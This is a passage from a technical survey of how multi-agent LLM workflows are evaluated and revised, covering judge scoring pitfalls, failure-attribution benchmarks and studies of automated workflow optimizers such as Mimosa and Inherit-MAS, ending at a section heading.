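The code that extracts a score from an evaluator's reply can fill in a number when it finds none. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. A second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge had no criteria to apply and returned prose without the expected rating fields. Whenever the code found no rating, it silently entered a 3.

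When the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, the system adopted the broken instructions as the best version so far, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

For example, if the reference ratings for four repositories are 2, 3, 3 and 4, a generous judge that answers 4, 4, 5 and 5 has an average error of 1.5, while a constant score of 3 has an average error of only 0.5. The constant has the lower error even though it can't be used to rank the repositories, which the generous judge puts in roughly the right order.

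The same kind of fault can give correct work a low score. Wahi also reports a prompt revision that made an agent return its findings as a list instead of the structure the scoring script expected. The findings were correct, but the script crashed. The crash either stopped the whole run or gave the revision a pass rate of zero, depending on how the surrounding software handled it.

Impossible totals can reveal a scoring error, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) recommends looking for them before trusting any verdict. In that study, the first set of verdicts on a small model's trivia answers had 190 marked correct, 10 marked retracted and none marked incorrect, but a model that small must have made some mistakes. The code had been matching the letters of "correct", which also occur inside "incorrect".

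When code can't read a verdict, it should record the verdict as missing. *JudgeSense* (2026) keeps the raw text of unreadable replies, never assigns them the nearest label, and counts refusals separately. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in a chatbot benchmark, likewise never fills in an invalid verdict.

Leaving missing scores blank can still bias an average. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), one judge failed to produce 54 of 8,400 scores, and 25 of those were for a single criterion, instruction following. Another judge's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts. An average of the remaining scores describes only the responses the judge scored, so an evaluation should also report how many scores are missing.

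A fixed output format prevents most of these gaps. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), code could read only about 76% of one judge's free-text verdicts, mainly because a tight limit on the judge's reasoning disrupted its output. With an enforced format, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. The format only ensures that the number is readable, and a model that must fill in a field labeled "precision" can still make up the value.

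Missing output from the workflow, by contrast, should count against the workflow. If the contract workflow returns nothing for a contract with ten problem clauses, it has missed all ten, and leaving that contract out would inflate its recall. The main evaluation in *ElectroChemLLM* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from chemistry papers, lowers the system's recall for each item it fails to extract.

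### Predictions labeled as predictions

An unmeasured score can be useful if everyone knows it is an estimate. In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict a workflow's accuracy before running it. They wanted to save money, since a search for a good workflow can use millions of tokens just running candidates on test questions. The model received the task description, the workflow's code and prompts, and a record of earlier workflows that listed its prediction and the measured score for each.

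On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.05 on average, but their correlation with the measured scores was only 0.05. They were close to the typical score but barely indicated which workflow was better, much like the column of 3s in Wahi's system.

Wang and colleagues therefore also ran each workflow on a small sample, 1% to 3% of the validation questions, and combined the two scores:

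$$\hat{S} = (1-\alpha)\,S_{pred} + \alpha\,S_{few}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is zero when the prediction and the sample roughly agree. Otherwise it increases with the disagreement and the sample size, up to a limit.

| Score | Average error | Correlation with measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small sample alone | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Combined | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The combined score is a compromise on both measures, but on five of six benchmarks it led to a better final workflow than either score did alone. Compared with a search that ran every candidate on the full validation set, it used 54% to 83% fewer tokens, and accuracy was an average of 0.61 percentage points lower. Those accuracy figures came from running the final workflows on test questions. The predicted scores only guided the search and would have been misleading if reported as results.

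### Explanations written after the score

The prediction prompt calls for a brief explanation before the score. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score can't have influenced the score and may only be a justification for it. A generator that relies on that explanation could use a round repairing something that had nothing to do with the low score.

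Wahi tested the order of score and explanation while trying to improve a judge of code quality over six rounds. In the first five, Wahi asked the judge for the score first. The table shows how many of the judge's ratings for 54 repositories exactly matched the reference ratings.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original prompt | 25 | 0.67 |
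| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limit on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification instructions | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limit on scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions made almost no difference. Moving the explanation ahead of the score, without changing the scoring guide, raised exact agreement from 42.6% in the worst round to 51.9%. That is a gain of five repositories over the worst round and three over the original prompt.

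Wahi ran each version once and reports that repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case. The improvement may well be real, and the lower average error supports this. Its meaning is less clear because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to match the engineers supplied the other 39 reference ratings, so the new order may have increased the judge's agreement with that model but not with people.

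*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a related change on several judges, removing the explanation altogether. On easier items, the judges' verdicts generally became less consistent. On harder items, the weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. These results measure consistency, not accuracy, and come from removing the explanation rather than moving it. Still, both studies support putting the reason first, and developers risk little by doing so because it only requires swapping two fields in a prompt.

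## Written critiques and locating the step that failed

Recall alone doesn't show which agent lost the contract workflow's missing clauses, so the critique has to.

### What a useful critique contains

Suppose the evaluator has the lawyer's list as well as the trace. A weak critique of the contract run might read:

> The report is well organized but misses several important clauses. The checker should be more thorough and consider every type of risk.

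None of this is false, but about all a generator can do with it is add "be thorough" to the checker's prompt, which would not bring back the clauses in the appendix. A useful critique would be more like this:

> The parser returned an error for pages 19 to 24. The reader passed on the clauses from pages 1 to 18 without mentioning the gap, so the checker never received clauses 36 and 39, which are on the lawyer's list. The reader's prompt has no instructions for parsing failures. It should tell the reader to compare the pages it received with the length of the document, and to try another parser if any are missing. The checker received clauses 9 and 22, which are also on the list, but did not flag them, and the trace does not show why.

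This version names the step that failed, cites evidence that anyone can look up, gives a likely cause and proposes a change. A complete critique would also cover the two false alarms. The parser error is in the trace, but the cause is an inference, and the change is untested until the workflow runs again. If the critique keeps the evidence separate from the proposed change, the generator can discard a change that fails and still use the evidence.

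*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim et al., 2026) collected human critiques with a similar structure. Three experts read failed runs and, for each step they blamed, wrote a reason and the action the agent should have taken. The correct action is easier to write than a prompt change. "Parse pages 19 to 24 with the other parser" would have fixed this run, but a new prompt also has to work on contracts that fail in other ways.

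### Why blame is hard to assign

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state the usual definition. Let $\Delta_i$ be 1 if correcting step $i$, and letting the run continue from there, would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The decisive error is at the earliest step that meets this condition:

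$$i^* = \min\{\,i \mid \Delta_i = 1\,\}$$

A step whose error a later agent repaired does not count as the failed step, because correcting it would not change the outcome. Correcting a step that repeats an earlier error might also make the run succeed, but the failed step is defined as the earliest one whose correction would do so.

If success means finding all ten clauses, the contract run has no single decisive error. Correcting the reader would recover two clauses and correcting the checker would recover two others, so neither repair alone would make the run succeed. An evaluator that must name one step will therefore leave out one of the two faults. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, instead requires evaluators to find every error in a trace. *DCFA* (2026), which presents an attribution method, argues that the single decisive error is the most useful target for repair. That is reasonable when one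 mistake caused all the others, but when the faults are independent, as in the contract run, a full list is better because the generator can repair both agents in the same round.

Errors also tend to surface late. A conventional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while an agent can fail silently and show the consequences many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). In a travel-planning example from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the lodging agent recorded nightly prices at step 73 as if they covered a two-night stay. Later agents planned with the wrong total and checked it repeatedly. One check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. In the benchmark's 1,140 failed runs, the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed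 it.

People have trouble with these traces too. When two of the benchmark's annotators independently read the same run, they agreed on the responsible agent 66% of the time and on the exact step only 40% of the time. In 38% of the comparisons their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

Fatigue may explain some of this, but people also disagree about what a correct run looks like. For example, In and colleagues describe a task on which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The two will blame different steps, and both choices are defensible. Of the steps that at least one of the three experts blamed, 56% were blamed by only one expert and 16% by all three.

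### Working backward from the reference answer

Many teams have reference answers only for the final output, because writing one for every agent takes a lot of work. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) describes a tool built at Sony that generates the missing ones.

The tool runs the workflow on a test case and saves each agent's input and output. It then works backward from the final reference answer, using a model to write what each agent should have produced. The model receives the agent's instructions, required output format, and place in the graph, along with what the agents directly after it need as input and the final reference answer. If an agent supplies several others, the model writes one expected output that should serve them all. Developers can inspect and edit these expected outputs or supply their own.

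For the contract, the expected report covers the lawyer's ten clauses, so the checker should have flagged those ten, and the reader should have passed on text that includes them.

Next, an evaluator compares each agent's actual output with the expected one. It scores the output from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and the tool combines these into one weighted score. By default, a weighted score of at least 0.8 is a pass, from 0.55 up to 0.8 is a warning, and anything lower is a fail. The evaluator also writes a short reason and suggests how to improve the prompt. The tool labels each agent as a pass, warning or fail on a diagram of the workflow and lists the failed agents first. When a developer selects an agent, a model drafts a new prompt, and the tool shows it beside the old one for the developer to accept, edit or reject.

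The labels can point to the wrong agent. Suppose the only criterion is the share of the ten clauses present in each agent's output. The reader's output includes eight, so it scores 0.8 and passes. The checker flags six, so it scores 0.6 and gets a warning, although the reader caused half of the four misses. The model bases the checker's expected output on what the writer needs rather than on what the checker received, so the checker loses points for the two clauses the reader left out.

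Kawamura and colleagues report two trials on workflows close to production use. In one, five agents checked documents against dozens of policy and style criteria, and accuracy on several dozen documents rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. Many of the accepted changes made the agents' intermediate outputs more explicit or tightened the criteria for scoring them. In the other, six agents recommended items to a user. Hit@5, the share of test cases in which a suitable item appeared among the top five recommendations, rose from 0.30 to 0.38.

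These are useful gains, but the trials don't show how much the inferred expectations contributed. Developers wrote and approved the prompt changes, and the trials had no comparison group without the tool. Engineers who spend several rounds revising a workflow's prompts would probably improve it anyway.

In a smaller test, the tool revised prompts by itself in five workflows that started with deliberately minimal ones. On four of them, the best score after three rounds beat the average of three unrevised runs. The score on a course-scheduling workflow rose from 0.19 to 0.80. On math word problems it stayed at zero, because the scoring gave almost no credit for a wrong final answer, however good the reasoning. The evaluator therefore couldn't show which revisions had brought the workflow closer to a correct answer.

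Six experienced developers also used the tool to debug a recommendation workflow with known failures, such as ignored requirements and badly ranked items. They liked seeing on the diagram which agent was likely at fault, the reason for each score, and the old and new prompts side by side. They also wanted better evidence that the scores and inferred expectations were reliable. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the developers found the right agent more often or faster, so it is evidence that the interface is appealing, not that the diagnoses are correct.

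The developers were right to worry about the expectations, because a final answer rarely determines what the intermediate steps produced. Suppose a revised checker flags fifteen clauses, including five doubtful ones, and the writer rereads them and drops those five. The report is perfect, but if the inferred expectation for the checker is exactly ten clauses, the evaluator will mark it down for five false alarms. A generator that acts on this critique will make the checker flag fewer clauses, and the checker may then miss real problems.

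A team could look for such mistakes with little effort by running the evaluator on workflows that reached the correct final answer and counting how many agents it marks as failing. Kawamura and colleagues do not report trying this. Some of those agents will have made real errors that a later agent repaired, but a high count would suggest that the expectations are too narrow.

### Following an error along the graph

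*AgentEval* judges each step by the inputs it actually received, except for planning steps, which it compares with the user's original request. It turns the trace into a graph of which steps depend on which, then goes through the steps in order. A judge model scores each one from 1 to 5 with a scoring guide for its type, such as planning, choosing a tool or writing the final answer. The judge sees the outputs of the preceding steps but not their scores, so a low score for an earlier step cannot directly influence the next score.

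When a step scores below its threshold, the system checks the steps that feed directly into it. If any of those also failed, the system marks the later failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring of them. Otherwise, it marks the step as a root cause. Across 450 test cases, 63% of the failures were inherited, so a critique that treated every failing step as a separate fault would direct the generator to the wrong step most of the time.

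In the contract run, the reader would probably fail for ignoring the parser error, and none of its inputs came from a failed step, so the rule would mark it as a root cause. Suppose the checker also fails, for overlooking two clauses it did receive. Because the reader failed too, the rule marks the checker's failure as inherited, and the diagnosis omits the checker's own mistake. The next round should reveal that mistake, once the reader works, but the rule can identify only one fault at a time along any chain of failing steps.

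The graph raised recall on the study's 195 failing steps from 0.67 to 0.89. Recall was only 0.41 when the judge saw just the final output, partly because that setup lets it catch an early failure only if the failure visibly spoils the result.

The graph helped even more when the task was to find the root cause. The system identified the correct root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the same judge scored each step without the graph. Pairs of human annotators agreed on the root cause 81% of the time. When the system was wrong, its answer was only one link away from the true cause in 72% of cases. The most common source of error was a step where several independent failures came together.

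Searching further back along the graph for the lowest score raised accuracy to 75%, but it also more than doubled how often the system attributed the failure to a distant step that hadn't caused it. Engineers who used the system found those mistakes so disruptive that the developers kept the simpler rule. That rule might also be better for an automated generator, since each wasted round uses up a full run of the workflow.

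As a further check, the study replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and rescored the later steps. Scores improved in 26 of them. This supports the diagnoses, but the same judge model gave the new scores, and a judge may rate a step higher just because its input looks better.

The system also helped in a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, where it traced 23% of a customer-service workflow's failures to a step that cut off part of the retrieved company policy. Fixing that bug lowered the workflow's failure rate by 8 percentage points. The median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the first figure comes from engineers' recollections and the second from system logs.

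All the main results come from one organization's workflows, which were mostly simple sequences averaging four to six steps. On outside benchmarks, root-cause accuracy fell to 55–61% for customer service and 52% for code editing. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better.

### How often models find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that started this line of research. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 short (about 9 steps on average) and 58 long (about 52). According to figures Liao and colleagues collected, prompted models in 2025 found the exact step that failed in 16% to 18% of the short runs and 5% to 7% of the long ones.

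Current models do better, especially when a method first selects and organizes the evidence. The table shows how often two recent models found the exact step when they read the whole trace in one pass and when they used such a method.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Model | Single reading | With a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40% | 52% |
| Who&When, long | 52 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3% | 33% |
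| LongRCA-Mini | about 160 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 30% |

The Who&When results come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The method starts from the final result and works back through the trace. It links steps using handoffs between agents and distinctive recurring details, such as numbers and quoted phrases. It gives the model the full records of the linked steps, with repeated text removed, and a brief outline of everything else. In a single call, the model then picks one of the linked steps as the one that failed. The method used fewer tokens than reading the whole trace, but it cannot find an error in a step it did not link.

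The 3% in the table is probably due more to the prompt than to Claude. Luo and colleagues tested three models with that prompt, and each found the exact step in only 2 of the 58 long runs. A different prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 29% without any selection of evidence. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which found the exact step in 25% to 39% of long runs when prompted directly. The percentages match a sample of 28 long runs, so the best and worst models were only four runs apart.

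LongRCA-Mini is a fixed sample of 200 runs from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Their method summarizes the trace in segments, picks out suspicious steps from the summaries, and retrieves the original text of those steps. Where possible, it adds the instruction that the suspected agent received, so the model can judge whether the agent made the mistake or followed a mistaken instruction. On the full benchmark, with a smaller model, the method found the exact step in 24% of runs.

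Naming the right agent may be enough for a generator that rewrites prompts, because an agent keeps the same prompt for all of its steps. Models are better at naming the agent than the step, and in the tests by Zheng, Wu and their team they named the right agent in 57% to 82% of runs. Such figures need to be compared with a baseline. On the full LongRCA benchmark, the method by Zhang and colleagues named the right role 51% of the time, but always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40%.

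A model may also pick up more from the trace than its answer shows. Zheng, Wu and their team trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the exact step that failed in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt on the same model. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the classifier learned from labeled failures. Developers also need access to a model's activations to use this technique.

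Inserted errors are much easier to locate than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run by how likely each was to be the decisive error. The program found the exact step in 91% of runs from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of runs with inserted errors, but in only 27% of natural failures from TraceElephant, another benchmark. The natural runs were also longer, at about 27 steps compared with 6, which accounts for some of the gap. But the program still found 87% of the inserted errors when the content words were masked, so it evidently needed little understanding of what the agents were doing. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can diagnose real failures.

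Locating the failed step also depends on what the trace records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, supplies complete traces for its 220 failed runs. If the contract workflow saved only the messages between agents, the trace would omit the parser error, and even a perfect evaluator could only guess why the appendix had disappeared.

In and colleagues argue that these benchmarks underrate models because they give no credit for blaming a step that a reasonable expert might also blame. They asked models to diagnose each run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The argument is partly right, since the annotators agreed on the exact step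 only 40% of the time and their labels therefore can't support a strict test. But 0.44 is still far from a perfect match, so long runs remain hard even with a more forgiving measure.

Combining one diagnosis from each of three different models usually worked better than asking one model three times. An evaluator could therefore give the generator a short ranked list of suspected steps instead of naming only one. On short natural failures, the program by Duan and colleagues ranked the correct step first 37% of the time and among its top three 78% of the time.

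Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their more accurate diagnoses lead to better repairs. *DoVer* (2025) tests a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and running the workflow again. With this method, 18% to 28% of failed attempts at general-assistant and web tasks succeeded, as did 49% of failed attempts on a set of math problems. A success shows that the change was sufficient, but not that the changed step was the original cause. For example, giving the writer the four missing clauses would improve the contract report, but the reader would still lose pages from the next contract that the parser couldn't handle.

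## Revising the workflow from scores and critiques

Two systems from 2026, Mimosa and Inherit-MAS, use an evaluator's scores to guide workflow revisions and a separate benchmark scorer to measure success. Their papers describe the revision procedures in enough detail to follow step by step.

### Mimosa: one change to the best workflow so far

Mimosa is the system that Legrand and colleagues built for scientific computing. It revises a workflow for one task at a time. The generator first searches an archive for a workflow written for a similar task, and adapts it if it finds one. None of the 102 benchmark tasks was similar enough to another, so in the tests the generator wrote every first version from scratch. After the first run, the system repeats four steps:

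1. The generator takes the highest-scoring workflow so far and makes one change. It can rewrite an agent's prompt, add or remove an agent, or redirect a link.
2. The worker agents run the new version.
3. The evaluator scores the run, and the software averages the scores.
4. If the average is higher than the previous best, the new version becomes the one to improve. Otherwise, the generator goes back to the old one.

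The loop ends when the average exceeds 0.9, or after 10 rounds.

With one change per round, it is easier to tell which change helped, but some repairs need two. In the contract workflow, giving the reader a second parser may not help until the reader's prompt explains when to use it. If the score stays the same after the parser is added, Mimosa discards that change.

Averaging the scores causes a different problem, because the search can stop even when the evaluator gives the answer a low score for plausibility. For example, scores of 1.0 for goal alignment, collaboration and output quality and 0.64 for plausibility average 0.91. The average can also steer the search toward a worse answer. If a workflow scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, its average is 0.75. If a revision then scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, its average is 0.80, so the generator builds on the revision even though plausibility fell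 from 0.9 to 0.5.

The evaluator prompt printed in the paper may further weaken the check on the answer, because it includes the criterion about the answer only when the developer supplies a reference answer. Without one, the prompt calls for only three scores, none of which directly concerns whether the answer is right. This doesn't match the paper's description, in which the evaluator judges plausibility when it has no reference.

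The description and the printed code also differ on what the generator receives. In the description, it gets the best workflow, the trace and the evaluator's feedback. In the code, it gets the workflow and the evaluation, and it gets the agents' own answers only if the evaluation is missing. The prompt labels the evaluation "the answer from each agent". If that code produced the published results, the generator had nothing to check a mistaken critique against.

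### What refinement achieved, and what it cost

Legrand and colleagues tested three worker models, all now well behind the best. Claude Opus 4.5 was both generator and evaluator throughout. The table gives the share of the 102 tasks solved, with the cost per task in brackets.

| Worker model | Single agent | First workflow | Refined workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2% ($0.05) | 32.4% ($0.38) | 43.1% ($1.70) |
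| GPT-4o | 3.8% ($0.56) | 18.6% ($1.00) | 21.6% ($3.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% ($1.46) | 31.3% ($2.20) | 30.3% ($7.80) |

Refinement raised the number of tasks solved by about eleven with DeepSeek and three with GPT-4o, and lowered it by one with Haiku. The team ran each configuration once. With 102 tasks, chance can easily move a success rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, so the changes with GPT-4o and Haiku are weak evidence of any effect. The gain with DeepSeek is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

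Refinement cost about $12 per additional task solved with DeepSeek and about $85 with GPT-4o. A single DeepSeek agent solved only five fewer tasks than the DeepSeek workflow, at one thirty-fourth of the price.

The single-agent scores for the other two models are a poor baseline because agents had to install their own software, and GPT-4o repeatedly failed to format its code as the framework required. With the software already installed and the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4o's published score on the same benchmark is 22.6%, slightly above its score with a refined workflow.

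The evaluator's scores rose in most rounds, and the average first fell in the tenth. However, the team pooled these scores across all three worker models, including Haiku, whose success rate did not improve. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of rising success, especially since the team hasn't measured how closely scores match success on individual tasks.

### Inherit-MAS: advice on each agent, then pruning and one edit

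Inherit-MAS, by Wei and colleagues, also revises a workflow for a single task and allows up to five versions. In the main tests, the worker agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini served as both generator and evaluator, with a separate prompt for each role.

The evaluator receives the task, the workflow, the final output, each agent's output and the evidence the tools returned. It never receives reference answers or benchmark results. It gives four scores from 0 to 100, for the likelihood that the task is complete, coverage of the requirements, support from the evidence, and overall quality. It also writes a short critique listing up to four things to keep and four to fix. When the outputs show which agents helped and which did not, it names them.

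The generator uses this advice in two steps. It first prunes the workflow by removing any agent that contributed nothing or did harm. The software rejects a removal that would leave the workflow unable to run. The generator then makes one edit to the remaining workflow. It can change an agent's prompt, subtask or tools, add or remove an agent or a link, or reorder an agent's inputs. The software offers only valid edits, so the generator can't create a loop or give an agent a forbidden tool. A valid edit keeps the workflow able to run but may make it worse.

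In the contract example, the evaluator might advise keeping the checker and writer and fixing the reader. The generator would then rewrite the reader's prompt without pruning any agents. When the new version runs, an agent can reuse its stored result only if everything it receives is unchanged. The reader now passes on more clauses, so the checker and writer have to run again.

This reuse lowered the worker agents' token use by 29% on one benchmark and 35% on another. Total token use fell by only 5% and 18%, because the generator and evaluator run again every time and account for more than half of the tokens.

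Unlike Mimosa, Inherit-MAS normally builds each new version on the latest one, even if an earlier version scored higher. A bad edit can therefore carry over into later versions. To limit the damage, the system stores every version's output and returns the highest-ranked one at the end. It ranks versions first by fewest errors, then by whether the output is valid, and then by the evaluator's scores, starting with overall quality. If the overall quality score has barely improved over the first four versions, the generator uses the last round to design a substantially different workflow.

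### Choosing among versions produced the gains

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 130 tasks from WorkBench, a benchmark of office work such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, and on 300 HotpotQA questions. After the runs finished, they used the official scorers to score what the system would have returned after each round. The share of WorkBench tasks completed rose from 46.2% to 55.4%. On HotpotQA, joint F1, which combines the answer with its supporting evidence, rose from 44.7 to 49.7. These figures are better evidence of progress than Mimosa's rising evaluator scores, because the official scorers used reference answers that the evaluator did not have.

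Part of the 9.2-point gain has little to do with critiques. For six WorkBench tasks, the generator's first workflow was invalid and never ran, so it counted as a failure. Measured from the first workflow that did run, the gain is 6.2 points, with the final output better on 12 tasks and worse on 4.

The team also compared different ways of choosing which version's output to return:

| Output returned | WorkBench completion | HotpotQA joint F1 |
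|---|---|---|
| First workflow that ran | 49.2% | 44.7 |
| Last version | 50.0% | 44.4 |
| Version that ranked highest | 55.4% | 49.7 |
| Best version, chosen with the official scorer | 63.1% | 56.3 |

The last version was about as good as the first. Some revisions were better and some were worse, and results improved only when the system chose among the versions. Of 466 changes from one WorkBench version to the next, 24 turned a failure into a success. Changes to the agents' tools fixed six tasks and broke nine.

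The bottom row of the table needs the official scorer, so a working system couldn't reliably match its results. But it shows how much a better evaluator could improve the system. On ten WorkBench tasks, the system returned a wrong version when another version was correct.

Some revisions worked well. On one HotpotQA question that required combining facts from two documents, the generator removed the planning agent and rewrote the research agent's prompt. The revised workflow found the missing fact that connected the documents, and joint F1 rose from 0.67 to 1.

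Wei and colleagues also compared the system with a single agent running on the same worker model:

| Worker model | Benchmark | Single agent | Inherit-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | WorkBench | 41.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | WorkBench | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | 37.1 | 42.7 |

The comparison gives Inherit-MAS an advantage because the single agent had only one attempt and no stronger model to plan its work or judge its output. On HotpotQA, the single agent could make four searches per question, while Inherit-MAS could make four for each of its five versions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the additional searches may explain some of the improvement there. With GPT-4o-mini, Inherit-MAS cost about 16 times as much as the single agent on WorkBench and 10 times as much on HotpotQA. With Qwen on WorkBench, Inherit-MAS did no better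 than the single agent.

### Optimizing on labeled examples

A company whose lawyer has already marked a set of contracts can run every version of the workflow on them, calculate F1, and keep the version with the highest score. It doesn't need a model to judge each workflow. The extraction system by Rao and colleagues worked this way and used lists of misses and false alarms to revise its prompt.

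In July 2025, *EvoAgentX* compared three methods for revising a workflow from scores or critiques. TextGrad has a model criticize the workflow's output, traces the criticism back to the prompts that produced the output, and rewrites those prompts. AFlow searches through versions of the workflow's code, using their scores to decide which to develop further. MIPRO generates possible instructions and worked examples for the prompts, then searches for the combination that scores best.

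| Method | HotpotQA (F1) | MBPP, writing code | MATH, math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 63.6 | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| TextGrad | 71.0 | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| AFlow | 65.1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| MIPRO | 69.2 | 68.0% | 72.3% |

TextGrad did best on two benchmarks and AFlow on the third, while MIPRO made the code-writing workflow slightly worse. The table has one figure per method with no measure of variation, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

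The paper's examples show that the methods can improve a workflow in very different ways. TextGrad expanded a two-sentence math prompt into several paragraphs, including an instruction to verify the answer. AFlow turned a single model call into a workflow that analyzes the problem, writes code to solve it, produces three separate solutions and chooses among them. Some of AFlow's gain may therefore come from giving the model more attempts at each question.

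Hu, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much labels add to a search that normally relies on an evaluator. Their system is also called EvoMAS, but it is not the one whose evaluator can search the web. It starts with workflows that people designed, then changes them one at a time or combines parts of two. Normally, a language model scores the results. For comparison, the team replaced those scores with ones based on the benchmarks' correct answers:

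| Benchmark | Evaluator's scores | Scores from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH-Mini, reasoning | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, fixing software | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 42.3% | 45.4% |

Hu and colleagues are too generous in concluding from these modest differences that the evaluator is highly effective. Even perfect scores add little when few of the candidate workflows are better than the rest. The system also runs the chosen workflow again to get its final answer, so a workflow that succeeded once by luck may fail the second time. Inherit-MAS returns a stored output instead of rerunning the workflow, and in its tests perfect choices would have added 7.7 points on WorkBench and 6.6 on HotpotQA.

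A search guided by an evaluator can nevertheless outperform one guided by labels. *HierFlow* divides each question into subtasks, searches for a good way to do each one, and revises the division when the subtasks go badly. A language model scores the candidates at every stage, without labeled examples. Using GPT-4o-mini throughout, *HierFlow* averaged 78.7 on five benchmarks, compared with 77.0 for AFlow and 72.2 for a single plain call to the model.

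The drawback is that it searches anew for every question, which took about four minutes and cost two cents per MATH problem, while AFlow searches once and reuses the workflow.

Reusing an optimized workflow works only if the new tasks resemble the labeled ones. A workflow that AFlow optimized on programming problems scored 66.6 on HotpotQA, below both a workflow optimized for HotpotQA (70.1) and a plain call to the model (67.3). A company that tunes its workflow on supplier contracts should test it again before using it on employment contracts. Labels are worth collecting when many similar tasks are coming, but for a single unusual task, an evaluator may be the only practical source of feedback.

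### Changing a model's weights instead of text

The systems described so far leave the models alone and revise prompts, code or links. Feedback can also train a model, such as the one that designs workflows. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each scored run shifts the designer's internal parameters, or weights, in the direction

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(W \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(W \mid x)$ is the probability that the designer produces workflow $W$ for task $x$, $r$ is the score, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average score. The designer becomes more likely to produce workflows that score above the baseline and less likely to produce those below it.

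The critique does not appear in this formula. In the contract example, a generator that rewrites text can read about the parser error in the critique and repair the reader's prompt after a single run. Training of this kind uses only the score of 0.8, so the designer has to try many workflows, with and without a second parser, to learn how much one helps. A critique can still contribute indirectly, for example if a generator uses it to write a better workflow and the designer then trains on the result.

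A bad prompt edit affects only the workflow that contains it, and an engineer can read and reverse it. A bad change to the designer model's weights can affect every workflow the model writes afterward. Nobody can read such a change directly, and undoing it means restoring an earlier copy of the model.

Over thousands of runs, random errors in the scores partly cancel out, but consistent ones do not. If the evaluator always treats automatic-renewal clauses as harmless, the designer may learn to leave them off the list of risks for every type of contract.

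So far, training the component that designs workflows has not brought an obvious advantage. The comparison in *HierFlow* includes two methods that do this. MaAS learns to choose from predefined building blocks, and DyFlow trains a designer that adjusts the workflow as it runs. MaAS averaged 77.4 and DyFlow 76.7, close to AFlow's 77.0 and a little below the 78.7 for HierFlow, which trains nothing. The comparison comes from HierFlow's own developers and uses only one small model, so it can't show which approach is better in general.

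Training can also limit a method to the tasks it was trained on, much as labeled examples limited AFlow. MaAS scored 69.0 on HotpotQA after training on HotpotQA, but 66.4 after training on programming problems, which is below the plain call's 67.3.

### Does the critique help?

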